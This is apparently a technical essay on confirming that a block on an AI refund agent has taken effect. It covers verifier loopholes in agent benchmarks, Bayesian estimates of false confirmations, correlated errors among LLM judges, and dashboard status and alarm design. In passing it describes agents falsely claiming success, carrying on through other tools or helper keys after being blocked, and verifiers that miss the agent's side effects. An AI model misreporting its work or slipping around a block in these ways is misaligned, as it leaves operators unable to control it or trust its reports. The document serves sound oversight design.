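Program designers call the change an operation should make its *postcondition*, and the requirement that everything else stay the same its *frame condition*. A block on an agent's refunds should meet both conditions. The agent's refunds should stop, while human staff can still issue refunds and customer records stay intact. Checking programs tend to be much better at verifying postconditions than frame conditions.

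In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested the checking programs of two benchmarks by adding mistakes to correct runs. When he left out work or entered a wrong value, he found no case in which a checker passed a wrong result. But AppWorld's checker passed a run that sent a coworker the same payment request twice, because it matched each new request to a person who owed money and didn't count the requests. Similarly, a check that every suspicious customer had "a blocked refund" could miss a second, successful refund to the same customer.

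In WorkArena, where agents fill in business forms, a script in the web page raised a flag if an agent changed a field it should have left alone. Submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the flag. When the checker ran only after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Evidence about a block could disappear in the same way if a gateway kept its count of late payments in memory and somebody restarted the gateway.

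Abrich designed the mistakes after reading the checkers' code, so his counts don't show how common such gaps are. Adding one line to count the new requests was enough to catch the duplicates. Because checkers can have these gaps, Advani's figures, which rely on AppWorld's checker, could miss some cases in which an agent claimed success after doing something extra.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, October 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype with both conditions built in. In one example, an agent has to postpone a briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must not. The screen lists the values the user wants, the values that must stay as they are, and the values the applications currently show.

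When the agent reports that it has finished, TaskVM doesn't yet mark the task complete. A separate verifier takes fresh screenshots and checks three things:

1. The new values are in place.
2. There is visible evidence that somebody made the change during the task, so the agent can't take credit for something that was already true.
3. The protected values are the same as before.

A lack of refunds doesn't prove that a block worked, because something else may have stopped them. If the payment provider had an outage at 10:00, no refunds would go out, and a ledger check would seem to confirm the block even if the block had never reached the gateway. The refunds would then resume when the provider recovered.

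With TaskVM, the agent met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for two more conventional agent designs using the same model. The difference is small for so few tasks, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as either. But it passed the benchmark's test of pause and stop commands in all 36 tasks. After a user changes the instructions, TaskVM discards any action the agent proposed under the old instructions but hasn't yet sent. It isn't claimed to recall actions already sent, so the queued refunds would still be a problem.

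The verifier has two other weaknesses. It reads only what is on the screen, so it can't protect a record that no window displays. In the experiments, GPT-5.6-sol also filled every role, including the agent and its verifier. The agent and verifier didn't share a conversation, but the researchers acknowledge that both could still make the same mistakes.

### Where to look, and for how long

One ledger entry is enough to show that a refund went out. But to confirm that refunds have stopped, someone has to check every place a refund could appear, for long enough that one probably would have appeared if the block had failed.

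Perez notes that an agent cut off from one tool may continue through another, so "the agent has stopped" is too vague to check. A confirmation has to specify what it covers. For the refund agent, that might be all refunds from the company's account made with the agent's key, a helper's key or the queue's key.

The time window should begin only after work already under way has had time to finish. If the provider may accept a cached key until 10:05:00, refunds before then show that the block is slow, but not that it will never work. Some systems also take time to show recent changes, so a check of the ledger at 10:05:01 could miss a refund made a second earlier.

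How long an agent must be inactive before a dashboard can confirm that it was blocked depends on how often it normally acts. Suppose an agent issues refunds at random moments, on average one every ten minutes, and would keep doing so if the block failed. The chance of seeing no refund for *t* minutes after a failed block is e^(−*t*/10), which is 90% for one minute, 37% for ten minutes and 5% for half an hour. A dashboard that confirmed blocks after one minute without a refund would therefore wrongly confirm nine out of ten failed blocks.

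Half an hour is a long time to wait in an emergency, and it would be far too short to confirm a block at night if the agent rarely issued refunds then. A test action avoids this wait by creating an attempt at a known time, so the operator gets evidence within seconds.

A usable confirmation might read: "No refunds under these three keys from 10:05 to 10:35, according to the provider's ledger at 10:36." This is much less satisfying than "Blocked", but another person could check it, and it covers only the period that was checked.

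### How much a confirmation proves

No check is perfect, so a confirmed block may still have failed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the probability that it did. The calculation uses three rates: how often blocks work, how often the check confirms a block that worked, and how often it confirms one that failed.

There seem to be no published measurements of these for AI agents, so the values here are only illustrative. Suppose that 98% of blocks work. The check confirms 99% of the working blocks and wrongly confirms 5% of the failed ones, the same rate as half an hour of silence in the refund example. For 100,000 blocks, this gives:

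| | Block worked | Block failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check confirms | 97,020 | 100 | 97,120 |
| Check doesn't confirm | 980 | 1,900 | 2,880 |
| Total | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

Before the check, an operator should think that the chance of failure is 2%, or 1 in 50. After a confirmation it is 100 in 97,120, or about 1 in 970. As a formula:

P(failed | confirmed) = (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00103

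By contrast, a light that only repeats the order comes on for all 98,000 working blocks and all 2,000 failed ones, so the chance of failure when it is lit is still 2,000 in 100,000, or 1 in 50. The light is correct 98% of the time, but the operator already knew that 98% of blocks work.

The strength of a confirmation depends on the ratio between how often the check confirms blocks that worked and how often it confirms blocks that failed. Here the ratio is 99% to 5%, or about 20, so a confirmation multiplies the odds that the block worked by about 20. For the light, the ratio is 1. A ledger check that waits only one minute is hardly better than the light, since it would confirm about 90% of failed blocks, and a confirmation would still leave about a 1 in 55 chance that the block had failed.

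Wrong confirmations are usually a bigger concern for designers than missed ones. If the check confirmed only 90% of working blocks instead of 99%, the chance that a confirmed block had actually failed would rise slightly, to about 1 in 880. If it confirmed 10% of failed blocks instead of 5%, that chance would double, to about 1 in 490.

The assumed 5% may be optimistic for checks that a language model performs or writes. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested two common kinds of checker for agents that use computers: a model that judges from images, and scripts that a model writes automatically. Across three test environments, these checkers passed between 15% and 28% of the tasks that agents had failed. If a block check gave false confirmations at the same rate, the chance that a confirmed block had not happened would be between about 1 in 315 and 1 in 175. The scripts sometimes checked the wrong place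 for the result. VeriCUA's own checker, which inspects the application before deciding what to test, passed failed tasks at about a quarter of their rate.

A checker in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) did worse. On simulated retail tasks, it rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. At those rates, a confirmation would only reduce the operator's doubt that the agent was blocked from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 100. These figures are for completed tasks, not blocks, and checking a ledger for one kind of payment should be easier than judging a whole retail order.

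The share of blocks that work also matters, and 98% may be far too high an estimate for a real emergency. An agent that has started several helpers is harder to block than one that hasn't. If only 80% of blocks worked in such cases, the same confirmation would be wrong about 1 time in 80.

### When the check doesn't confirm the block

In the table, the check fails to confirm 2,880 blocks, and 1,900 of those (66%) really did fail. An operator who sees "not confirmed" would therefore be wrong about two times out of three if they assumed that the check was faulty because blocks nearly always work.

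This holds only if the check read the ledger and found no confirmation. Suppose it also can't reach the ledger 3% of the time, whether or not the block worked. Out of 100,000 cases, that leaves 3,000 in which the check provides no evidence about the block, and only 60 of those are real failures. If the dashboard also labeled these "not confirmed", the share of real failures under that label would fall from two thirds to about one third, and operators would have good reason to take the message less seriously.

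A check therefore needs to allow for an inconclusive result. Mansoor and colleagues include an "unknown" result for this purpose, and *VeriCUA* abstains when its findings are inconclusive or its separate verification attempts disagree. After an abstention, the operator's doubt stays close to its earlier level of 1 in 50.

### Checks that share a cause of error

A second check can greatly reduce the doubt, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose the company adds another check with the same error rates, and the two make mistakes independently. The first check wrongly confirms 100 failed blocks, and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, or five. Both checks confirm about 96,050 of the working blocks. When both confirm that a block worked, the chance that it failed is about 1 in 19,200.

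Suppose both checks read the same copy of the ledger, and that copy sometimes stops updating. If this causes 60 of each check's 100 wrong confirmations, the second check will repeat those 60 mistakes. Even if it catches nearly all of the other 40, the remaining doubt is about 1 in 1,600, only a small improvement on the 1 in 970 left by a single check. If every mistake came from the shared copy and the checks always agreed, the second check would not reduce the doubt at all.

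| Evidence after the order | Remaining chance that the block failed |
|---|---|
| A light that repeats the order | 1 in 50 |
| One check confirms | About 1 in 970 |
| Two checks confirm, with 60% of wrong confirmations from a shared source | About 1 in 1,600 |
| Two independent checks confirm | About 1 in 19,200 |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same failure when a model judges an agent. The two can agree because both relied on the same outdated source. A judge is most useful when it reads evidence the agent did not use. Using a different model as the judge would not help if it read the same outdated source.

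Different models also share mistakes for less obvious reasons. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose the better of two answers and measured how strongly their errors went together. The average correlation was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

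10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

So ten judges in full agreement gave about as much evidence as three or four independent ones. Better models didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. By the same formula, the three combined were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

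Other studies differ on how much it helps to use a variety of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer, which suggests that mixing developers helps, but Hossain and colleagues found about as many between models from different companies as between models from the same company. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), mixing model families made errors less correlated, but the models still shared a blind spot.

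The most encouraging result comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), where three leading models checked agents' work against lists of requirements. This task is closer to checking whether an agent was blocked than choosing between two answers is. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding tasks. But low overlap doesn't establish that the errors are independent, because models that are rarely wrong would have little overlap even by chance.

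For the refund agent, a company that can run two checks would probably do best to combine the provider's ledger with a test refund, since the ledger's weakness is that it can be out of date, while the test's is that it can take the wrong route. Both still depend on the provider, so an outage there could stop both new ledger entries and the test refund. The reason given for refusing the test refund would help distinguish an outage from a block.

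## Status categories and display rules for the dashboard

An operator won't read a ledger during an incident, so the dashboard has to turn the results of its checks into a short label. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), usually called NUREG-0700, contains the criteria that the agency's staff use to review control rooms, including rules for this kind of display. Under Guideline 1.1-15, a display should make clear whether it shows what someone has ordered or the actual state of the equipment.

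The criteria aren't binding, and the evidence behind some of them is thin. The NRC's *Soft Controls* (2000) covers on-screen buttons and other controls that work through software. It links most of the problems the researchers found to poor feedback, which left operators unaware of wrong actions and their consequences. But the researchers relied largely on incident reports, interviews and general research on computer use, because they found few experiments on soft controls in industrial plants.

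### Five statuses

The status model proposed here applies guideline 1.1-15 to AI agents. Nobody appears to have tested this exact set of statuses with people who supervise agents.

In the refund example, suppose the "Block payments" button sends two orders, one for the gateway to refuse the agent's refund calls and one for the credential service to revoke the three keys that can pay refunds. Those keys belong to the agent, its helper and the queue. As before, the payment provider can cache its approval of a key for up to five minutes. The time limits below suit this example, and another system would need different ones.

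| Status | What starts it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | An operator issues the order | 5 seconds from the order |
| Acknowledged | Every component that received the order accepts it | 6 minutes from the order |
| Verified | An independent check confirms the whole block | 1 hour from the observation |
| Contradicted | Independent evidence shows a refund after the order | None; a later check must confirm the block |
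| Unknown | A time limit passes, a component refuses the order, or a restart makes earlier evidence unreliable | None; new evidence ends it |

The six minutes allow five minutes for the cached approvals to expire and one minute for the check. While a block is requested or acknowledged, nobody knows whether refunds have stopped, but the evidence isn't yet overdue. The status becomes unknown once the evidence is overdue.

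The dashboard can choose the status with five rules. It runs through them in order, at least once a second and whenever new information arrives, and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If independent evidence shows a refund after the order, and no check of a later period has confirmed the block, show "Contradicted".
2. If a check has confirmed the whole of the current block, and the evidence is within its freshness limit, show "Verified".
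3. If every component has accepted the order, and the six minutes haven't passed, show "Acknowledged".
4. If no component has refused the order, and the five seconds haven't passed, show "Requested".
5. Otherwise, show "Unknown".

The last rule makes "Unknown" the default, so if a programmer forgets a case or a data source fails unexpectedly, the operator sees "Unknown" rather than the last reassuring status. None of the rules uses the agent's own report, so an agent can't change its status by claiming to have stopped.

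"Contradicted" stays on display when no new evidence arrives, the one exception to the rule that missing evidence leads to "Unknown". Two refunds at 10:00:04 prove only that the block wasn't holding at that moment, so its state a minute later is strictly unknown. But if the label changed back to "Unknown", a known failure would soon look less serious merely because time had passed.

Some orders need an extra time limit. A process may take a few seconds to shut down, so a reading that shows it still running should count as a contradiction only after that time. A refund is different because the money has already left and the operator may still be able to recover it.

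### The refund block, second by second

In this run, the company lets the dashboard show "Verified" only after the provider has refused a one-cent test refund under each of the three keys and the ledger shows no refunds since the cached approvals expired. The last column shows what the operator would see if the dashboard couldn't reach the ledger.

| Time | Event | Status | Status without the ledger |
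|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Operator presses "Block payments" | Requested | Requested |
| 10:00:01 | Gateway and credential service accept | Acknowledged | Acknowledged |
| 10:00:02 | Nothing new | Acknowledged | Acknowledged |
| 10:00:03 | Nothing new | Acknowledged | Acknowledged |
| 10:00:04 | Two queued refunds go out | Contradicted | Acknowledged |
| 10:05:00 | Last cached approval expires | Contradicted | Acknowledged |
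| 10:05:10 | Provider refuses all three test refunds; ledger, where available, shows none since 10:05:00 | Verified | Acknowledged |
| 10:06:00 | Six-minute limit passes | Verified | Unknown |
| 11:05:10 | Confirmation is an hour old, with no newer check | Unknown | Unknown |

Without the ledger, the screen shows "Acknowledged" for almost six minutes while two refunds go out, so the wording has to make clear that nobody has checked the effect yet.

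When the status changes to "Verified" at 10:05:10, the screen should still list the two refunds. The block now works, but somebody has to decide whether to recover the money.

### Desired and observed state in software

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on large groups of computers, keeps orders and observations in separate parts of the same record. Someone who wants three copies of a program writes 3 in the *spec*, which holds the desired state. Kubernetes puts the number it finds running in the *status*. A program called a controller repeatedly compares the two and starts or stops copies until they match. If one copy crashes, the status falls to 2 while the spec stays at 3, so the controller starts a replacement.

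Each change to the spec also receives a higher version number, and many controllers record the latest version they have processed. An administrator can therefore tell whether a status refers to the current spec or an earlier one. The refund dashboard needs the same protection so that a confirmation of yesterday's block isn't mistaken for confirmation of today's.

Kubernetes also has a status for missing evidence. Each computer regularly reports its health, and if the reports stop, Kubernetes changes the computer's condition to "Unknown", by default in less than a minute. If someone then deletes a program on that computer, Kubernetes normally keeps the program's record, because it can't confirm that the program has stopped. An administrator can force the deletion, but this removes only the record, and the program may still be running. Likewise, a dashboard shouldn't drop an agent from its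 list just because it has lost contact with the agent.

Separate storage doesn't make the evidence independent, though. In Kubernetes, the software that carries out an order on a computer usually also reports the result. That is generally good enough for keeping a website running, but a safety status needs an independent source, such as the provider's ledger.

Automatic correction can also hide a problem. Suppose a faulty update removes the refund block every ten minutes and a controller restores it a minute later. The agent can issue refunds for one minute in every ten, but an operator who looks occasionally will probably see a working block. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) warns of this in nuclear plants, where automation can mask a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. The dashboard should therefore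 count the times the controller restores each block.

Yang and colleagues use the same separation in TaskVM. When a user edits a desired value, the observed value stays the same until a fresh observation shows a change. If someone else changes a shared document in the meantime, TaskVM marks the conflict and leaves the user to settle it. This seems right for blocks too, because a controller that silently restores a block could undo another administrator's sensible decision to lift it. Under Guideline 7.1-4 in NUREG-0700, designers should similarly make sure operators don't unknowingly reverse each other's actions.

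### How long a confirmation should count

A block that worked at 10:05 can stop working later, for example when someone restores an old configuration. The freshness limit should depend on how often blocks fail this way and how much harm the agent could do before anyone notices.

Suppose that blocks lapse at a constant rate of one per 1,000 hours, and that each check restores any block that has lapsed. The share of blocks that have lapsed *t* hours after a check is:

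1 − e^(−*t*/1000)

If the company checks every 24 hours, this gives about 2.4% just before the next check. The average over the whole day is about half that:

1 − (1 − e^(−0.024)) / 0.024 ≈ 1.2%

The company can set a limit by deciding what share of lapsed blocks it will tolerate and solving for *t*. At this rate, tolerating 1% allows a limit of about ten hours, and tolerating 0.1% allows about one hour.

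Shortening the limit eventually stops helping much, because the check itself can be wrong. With the illustrative error rates used earlier for a single check, about 1 in 970 confirmed blocks had already failed when it was checked. After an hour, blocks that lapse after the check raise this to about 1 in 490. A 15-minute limit would lower it only to about 1 in 780 and would require four times as many checks.

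How often to check a block also depends on the harm the agent could do if it lapsed. With daily checks, a lapsed block goes unnoticed for about 12 hours on average. An agent that issues a $90 refund every ten minutes could pay out $6,480 in that time. With hourly checks, the average falls to half an hour, or $270. For an agent that can only draft emails, daily checks might be enough.

Companies can estimate the lapse rate from their own records, but they need many hours of observation. If a company has watched blocks for a combined 3,000 hours and seen no lapses, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one lapse per 1,000 hours, the upper end of a 95% confidence range.

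The rate probably isn't constant either, since lapses are likely to cluster around software updates and restarts. An update or restart should therefore end a confirmation immediately. So should the addition of a new helper or key, because the old check didn't cover it. If the block expires at noon, the confirmation can't count after noon.

The dashboard should count the age from the moment the evidence describes, not from the last screen refresh or the last time it read its copy of the ledger.

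The interval between checks also needs to be shorter than the limit. With a one-hour limit and a check every 25 minutes, one failed check doesn't change the status, but two in a row make it unknown.

### Summaries for groups of agents

An operator who supervises many agents needs a single line for each group. The dashboard should show a group as blocked only if every member is verified as blocked. Otherwise, it should show how many agents are in each status.

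If an operator orders a block on ten refund agents, and the dashboard verifies it for nine but has no evidence about the tenth, the status line should read "1 unknown, 9 verified". "Blocked" would give false assurance about the tenth agent, and "90% blocked" is hardly better, because one unblocked agent may be able to issue refunds to every customer.

The most serious statuses should come first, so that "1 contradicted" doesn't follow a long row of harmless counts. Similarly, under NRC guideline 4.2.9-7, a symbol shared by several alarms takes the highest priority of any active alarm it represents, and under guideline 4.2.9-8, the operator can open the individual alarms. For the same reason, a group's line should show the age of its oldest confirmation, not its newest.

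The dashboard should show a group with no listed agents as "Unknown" unless another source confirms that the group is empty. In ordinary programming logic, "every member is verified" is true of a group with no members, so if the dashboard lost its list of agents, a literal version of the rule would show the group as blocked. The credential service's list of active keys could confirm that there are no agents, and it could also reveal a helper that the dashboard had never listed.

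A group's status is less certain the larger the group is, even when every member is verified. If each confirmation has a 1 in 970 chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten blocks has failed is about 1%. For 1,000 agents it is about 64%. A company with that many agents needs much stronger checks on each one before it can trust the summary. If each agent has two independent checks with a combined 1 in 19,200 chance of error, the figure for 1,000 agents falls to about 5%.

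### Wording and colour

Guideline 1.1-5 calls for a one-to-one match between what a display shows and the state it represents, so each status needs its own wording. This is one workable set:

| Status | Example wording | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Block requested at 10:00:00 | White, with an empty circle |
| Acknowledged | Order accepted, effect not yet checked | White, with a half-filled circle |
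| Verified | Refunds blocked, checked at 10:05:10 | Dark blue, with a tick |
| Contradicted | NOT BLOCKED: 2 refunds since the order | Red, with a cross |
| Unknown | Can't confirm block: ledger unavailable | Yellow, with a question mark |

Green can be ambiguous as the colour for "Verified". The NRC lists "safe" among green's usual meanings, but it also notes that people with experience of fossil-fuel power plants typically associate red with an open valve and green with a closed one, while people from the Navy typically have the opposite association. On a payments screen, green could similarly mean that the block is working or that payments are flowing.

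To avoid this, the colours here represent only what the evidence shows about the block, never whether the agent is running. Guideline 1.3.8-12 also recommends avoiding red and green together where possible, which is another reason to choose blue. Red and yellow attract attention well, whereas white and dark blue do not, so the two statuses that need action stand out. "Requested" and "Acknowledged" share a colour because the operator waits in both cases.

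The statuses have symbols as well as colours because Guideline 1.3.8-10 requires a second cue for people with impaired colour vision and for black-and-white printouts. An unlit or missing label shouldn't carry a meaning, because it could also be the result of a fault. At Salem, the unlit light could mean either that the valve was ready or that the switch behind the light had failed.

### Where the evidence came from and how old it is

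Selecting a label should open the evidence behind it. Guideline 14.3-1, from the NRC's work on degraded displays, separates information that a user entered, a sensor measured, or software calculated from other readings. In the refund example, the order is something a user entered, a refund in the ledger is close to a measurement, and "9 verified" is a calculation. The distinction matters because a calculated value can look healthy when one of its inputs is wrong.

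Guidelines 14.3-3 and 14.3-4 also separate data that failed a check from data that nobody could check. For example, a ledger entry with a future date is invalid, while an entry that the dashboard can't compare with anything else is unvalidated, though an experienced operator may still find it useful. Guideline 14.3-5 puts a simple quality mark on the main display and the individual readings on another page.

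For a verified block, the detail page might show:

- what the block covers, in this case refunds under three named keys;
- which checks confirmed it, with the provider's reason for refusing each test refund;
- when each check made its observation, and when the confirmation expires;
- any refunds that went out after the order, and whether the company can still recover them.

The idea for the last item comes from TaskVM, which labels each action as reversible, irreversible, or possible to offset with a further action. Yang and colleagues give a completed financial settlement as an example of an irreversible action. An operator who sees "2 refunds since the order" needs this information to decide whether calling the provider is worth the time.

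The display itself can fail. If an operator's browser loses its connection at 10:10, the word "Verified" could stay on the screen all afternoon. Under Guideline 14.2-2, failures in the information system should visibly change the display. The browser should therefore run its own timer and change the label to "Unknown" when the confirmation expires, without waiting for an instruction from the server. A clock on the screen also helps, because if it freezes, the operator can easily tell that the display has stopped.

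Operators could mistake a failed instrument for a real problem, but the NRC suggests that the opposite mistake, dismissing a real problem as a bad reading, may matter more. This is a strong reason to keep "Contradicted" separate from "Unknown". If a single warning covered both, operators who had seen the ledger connection fail several times might assume that two real refunds were another connection fault.

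### Protections that someone has switched off

Comparing desired and observed state can miss a disabled safeguard. If an engineer deliberately disables a refund limit for maintenance, both states are "off", so the dashboard shows no problem, even if the engineer then forgets to turn the limit back on.

The dashboard therefore needs a separate list of protections that should normally be on, and it should show any that are off. An entry could read: "Refund limit OFF since 14:20, switched off by J. Lee for testing, due back at 15:00." If nobody restores the limit by 15:00, the desired state should return to "on", and comparing it with the verified state will show that the limit is still off.

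Similarly, the NRC's alarm guideline 4.4.3-2 says that an alarm staff have taken out of service should never light up or sound. Under guideline 4.4.3-3, operators must still be able to recognise promptly that it is out of service. A disabled protection on an agent dashboard should likewise raise no alerts but be easy to recognise as disabled. Operators could too easily miss that it was disabled if the dashboard hid it from the list or showed it with its old settings and a small grey switch.

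A protection in "observe" mode needs its own wording, such as "Recording only, not blocking". It should never appear as verified, however many denials it has logged.

When the operator lifts a block by pressing "Allow payments", all the refunds still in the queue could go out at once, including the suspicious ones. Under Guideline 7.3.4-5, a blocked action shouldn't start automatically just because the condition that blocked it has changed. The dashboard should show the waiting refunds and let the operator choose which ones to release.

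### Whether five statuses clutter the screen

A reasonable objection is that operators already have too much to look at, and that five statuses with sources, ages and scopes could hide the one fact that matters. The NRC's guidelines support this concern. The agency recommends presenting the simplest information that does the job (guideline 1.5-6), and says displays made up mostly of text and numbers should generally fill no more than a quarter of the screen (guideline 1.5-8).

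A two-level display keeps most of the detail off the screen until it is needed. Suppose a company has 40 agents in four teams, and the dashboard holds six facts about each agent's block. Showing everything at once would put 240 items on the screen. While every block is verified, an overview with one line per team needs only a status and an age on each line, or eight items in total. If an agent's block is contradicted, its team's line expands to show the counts, and the operator can open the line to find the agent.

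But according to Guideline 1.1-14, operators may be less willing to search for information they have to navigate to, and less likely to come across it by chance. The guideline describes this as a particular danger with very reliable automation, because people rarely suspect such automation. So the overview must always show the number of contradicted and unknown blocks, while the evidence for verified ones can go on the second level.

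The designer could also merge some statuses on the overview. "Requested" and "Acknowledged" could become "Pending", because neither requires action until a time limit passes. "Unknown" and "Verified" can't share a label, since that would hide the missing evidence. Merging everything except "Verified" into a single warning would be simpler, but every new order would then appear as a warning for several minutes. Experiments would help show how people respond to graded warnings.

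Yang and colleagues had 37 people supervise recorded AI agent runs, once with TaskVM and once with a chat window beside a recording of the agent's screen. Participants rated their workload at about 30 out of 100 with TaskVM and 39 with the chat window. They took a median of 85 seconds to intervene with TaskVM and 66 with the chat window. Either difference could be due to chance. In both conditions, 18 of the 35 scored interventions had succeeded by the end of the task.

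TaskVM's extra fields therefore didn't obviously overwhelm people, but may have slowed them down. The two interfaces differed in so many ways that we can't tell from the study how many statuses are too many. A company with three agents could probably put everything on one screen, while one with hundreds would need the overview.

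## Keeping alarms within what an operator can handle

If a dashboard sounded an alarm whenever a block's status changed, an operator with three agents might not mind, but an operator with hundreds would hear alarms all day. Nearly all of them would be for blocks that had worked, and the operator could easily miss the one that had failed. The refining, chemical and power industries have studied for decades how many alarms one person can handle, so the alarm figures in this section come from them. Studies of people approving AI agents' actions are much newer, mostly from 2026.

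### What counts as an alarm

ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems in process plants, defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) treats the need for a response as one of the most important principles in the field. If the operator doesn't need to act, the message belongs in a log or on a status display. exida's *Alarm Management* adds that the signal must be meant for the operator, not for an engineer or a manager, and must indicate a problem rather than a normal condition, such as a pump that somebody has switched off.

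By this definition, the refund dashboard should sound an alarm only for "Contradicted" and "Unknown", and for "Unknown" only if the operator can respond, for example by pausing the agent another way. When a gateway refuses a refund as intended, a log entry is enough.

The best-known numerical limits come from ISA-18.2 and from EEMUA 191, a guide that an association of industrial equipment users first published in 1999. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is its fourth edition. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, reproduce the first edition's limits, adding their own labels for two ranges that EEMUA had left blank (2 to 5 in normal running and 10 to 20 after an upset):

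| Alarms in ten minutes | In normal running | Just after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely too demanding | Should be manageable, unless several need a complex response |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
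| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive; operators will probably stop using the alarms |

ISA-18.2 has similar limits. According to IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), an alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time (about seven hours a month) in flood.

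### The evidence for the limits

The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes has some support from measurements. Reising and two colleagues had earlier studied videos of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator, and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Other research suggested that people shouldn't be busy for more than 80% of the available time. Together these give

49 / 0.8 ≈ 61 seconds per alarm,

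or about ten alarms in ten minutes.

The limit of one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation is closer to a rule of thumb. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant recover. ISA Interchange, the blog of the society that publishes ISA-18.2, gives much the same limits but notes that "Not everyone agrees with these numbers".

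To find out whether real plants could meet the limits, Reising and Montgomery collected records from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, with a median of 1.77. About a third averaged less than one, so the limit for normal running is achievable.

The limit for upsets was much harder to meet. No console stayed within ten alarms per ten minutes throughout, and 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100. Two never exceeded 20, but they may not have had a serious upset during data collection. The industry as a whole probably did worse, since companies had data more readily available for their better consoles.

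The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives higher figures, with averages of 5 to 9 alarms per ten minutes and peaks from 180 in petrochemical plants to 350 in power stations. They come from Matrikon, a vendor, and the Energy Institute doesn't explain how Matrikon collected them. If they are roughly right, the flood of about 250 alarms per ten minutes at Milford Haven was not unusual.

Operators may ignore alarms even when the average rate is within the limits. At Longford, an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms. The Energy Institute blames the volume, which was 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. But 300 to 400 a day is only two or three per ten minutes, about the average in Reising and Montgomery's survey. Operators had probably learned that many of the alarms didn't need a response.

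### Experiments with students and professionals

The limits may be stricter than they need to be. In Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, David Strobhar and Craig Harvey describe two experiments at Louisiana State University. In the first, students ran a simulated pipeline while alarms arrived over ten minutes. They responded equally fast when there were one, two, five or ten alarms, and significantly more slowly when there were 20.

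The second experiment used refinery operators and pipeline controllers, who worked for an hour at each of several higher alarm rates. They took 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms per ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds at 30. A queue formed at the 30-alarm rate because handling ten minutes' worth of alarms took about 13 minutes.

The professionals also repeated part of the students' test. At ten alarms per ten minutes, the two groups performed about the same, but at 20, the professionals were about twice as fast. A company that tries out a new dashboard on a quiet day could therefore underestimate how much training its staff need for a serious incident.

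Strobhar and Harvey consider the published limits conservative, but their participants had nothing to do except respond to alarms. Real operators also adjust the plant, answer the telephone and write reports. This may partly explain why Reising's operators took 49 seconds per alarm, about twice as long as Strobhar and Harvey's participants.

The time an operator needs to handle an alarm depends on the work it causes, and nobody seems to have measured this for agent dashboards. An operator who has to open a ledger, find two refunds and call the payment provider may well need four minutes. At the same 80% workload, the operator could handle only two such alarms in ten minutes, a fifth of the usual flood limit.

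More recent simulator work suggests that filtering alarms helps most during a flood of them. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. One group saw every alarm, while another had the less critical ones filtered out. The filter made little difference in two scenarios with few alarms. In a third, a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and fewer people with the filter let the reactor reach its upper temperature alarm. They also kept the reactor under control for longer.

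The study also reports that this group adjusted the cooling less accurately. However, it scores accuracy by squared error, where higher is worse, so it is hard to be sure which group did better on this measure.

### Ways to reduce alarms and what they can hide

A few faulty or badly designed alarms often produce most of the alarm activity. At one petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms produced 85% of it, and one went off 921 times in a week. Fixing or removing these alarms is cheap and carries little risk. One site in Reising and Montgomery's study cut its average alarm rate by about 75% in six months, mostly by doing this routinely, but it still had alarm floods after major upsets.

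The number of configured alarms matters less than whether each one is justified. Another site reviewed all its alarms and cut the average alarm rate by a third, even though it ended up with nearly 20% more configured alarms than before.

An alarm chatters when it repeatedly switches on and off. One remedy is a *deadband*, a gap between the value that starts the alarm and the value that clears it. Suppose the refund dashboard sounds an alarm when more than 50 refunds are waiting. If the queue hovers around 50, the alarm could go off every few seconds. With a deadband of ten, it clears only when the queue falls below 40. The drawback is that the alarm stays on when the queue has dropped to 45 and the problem may already be over.

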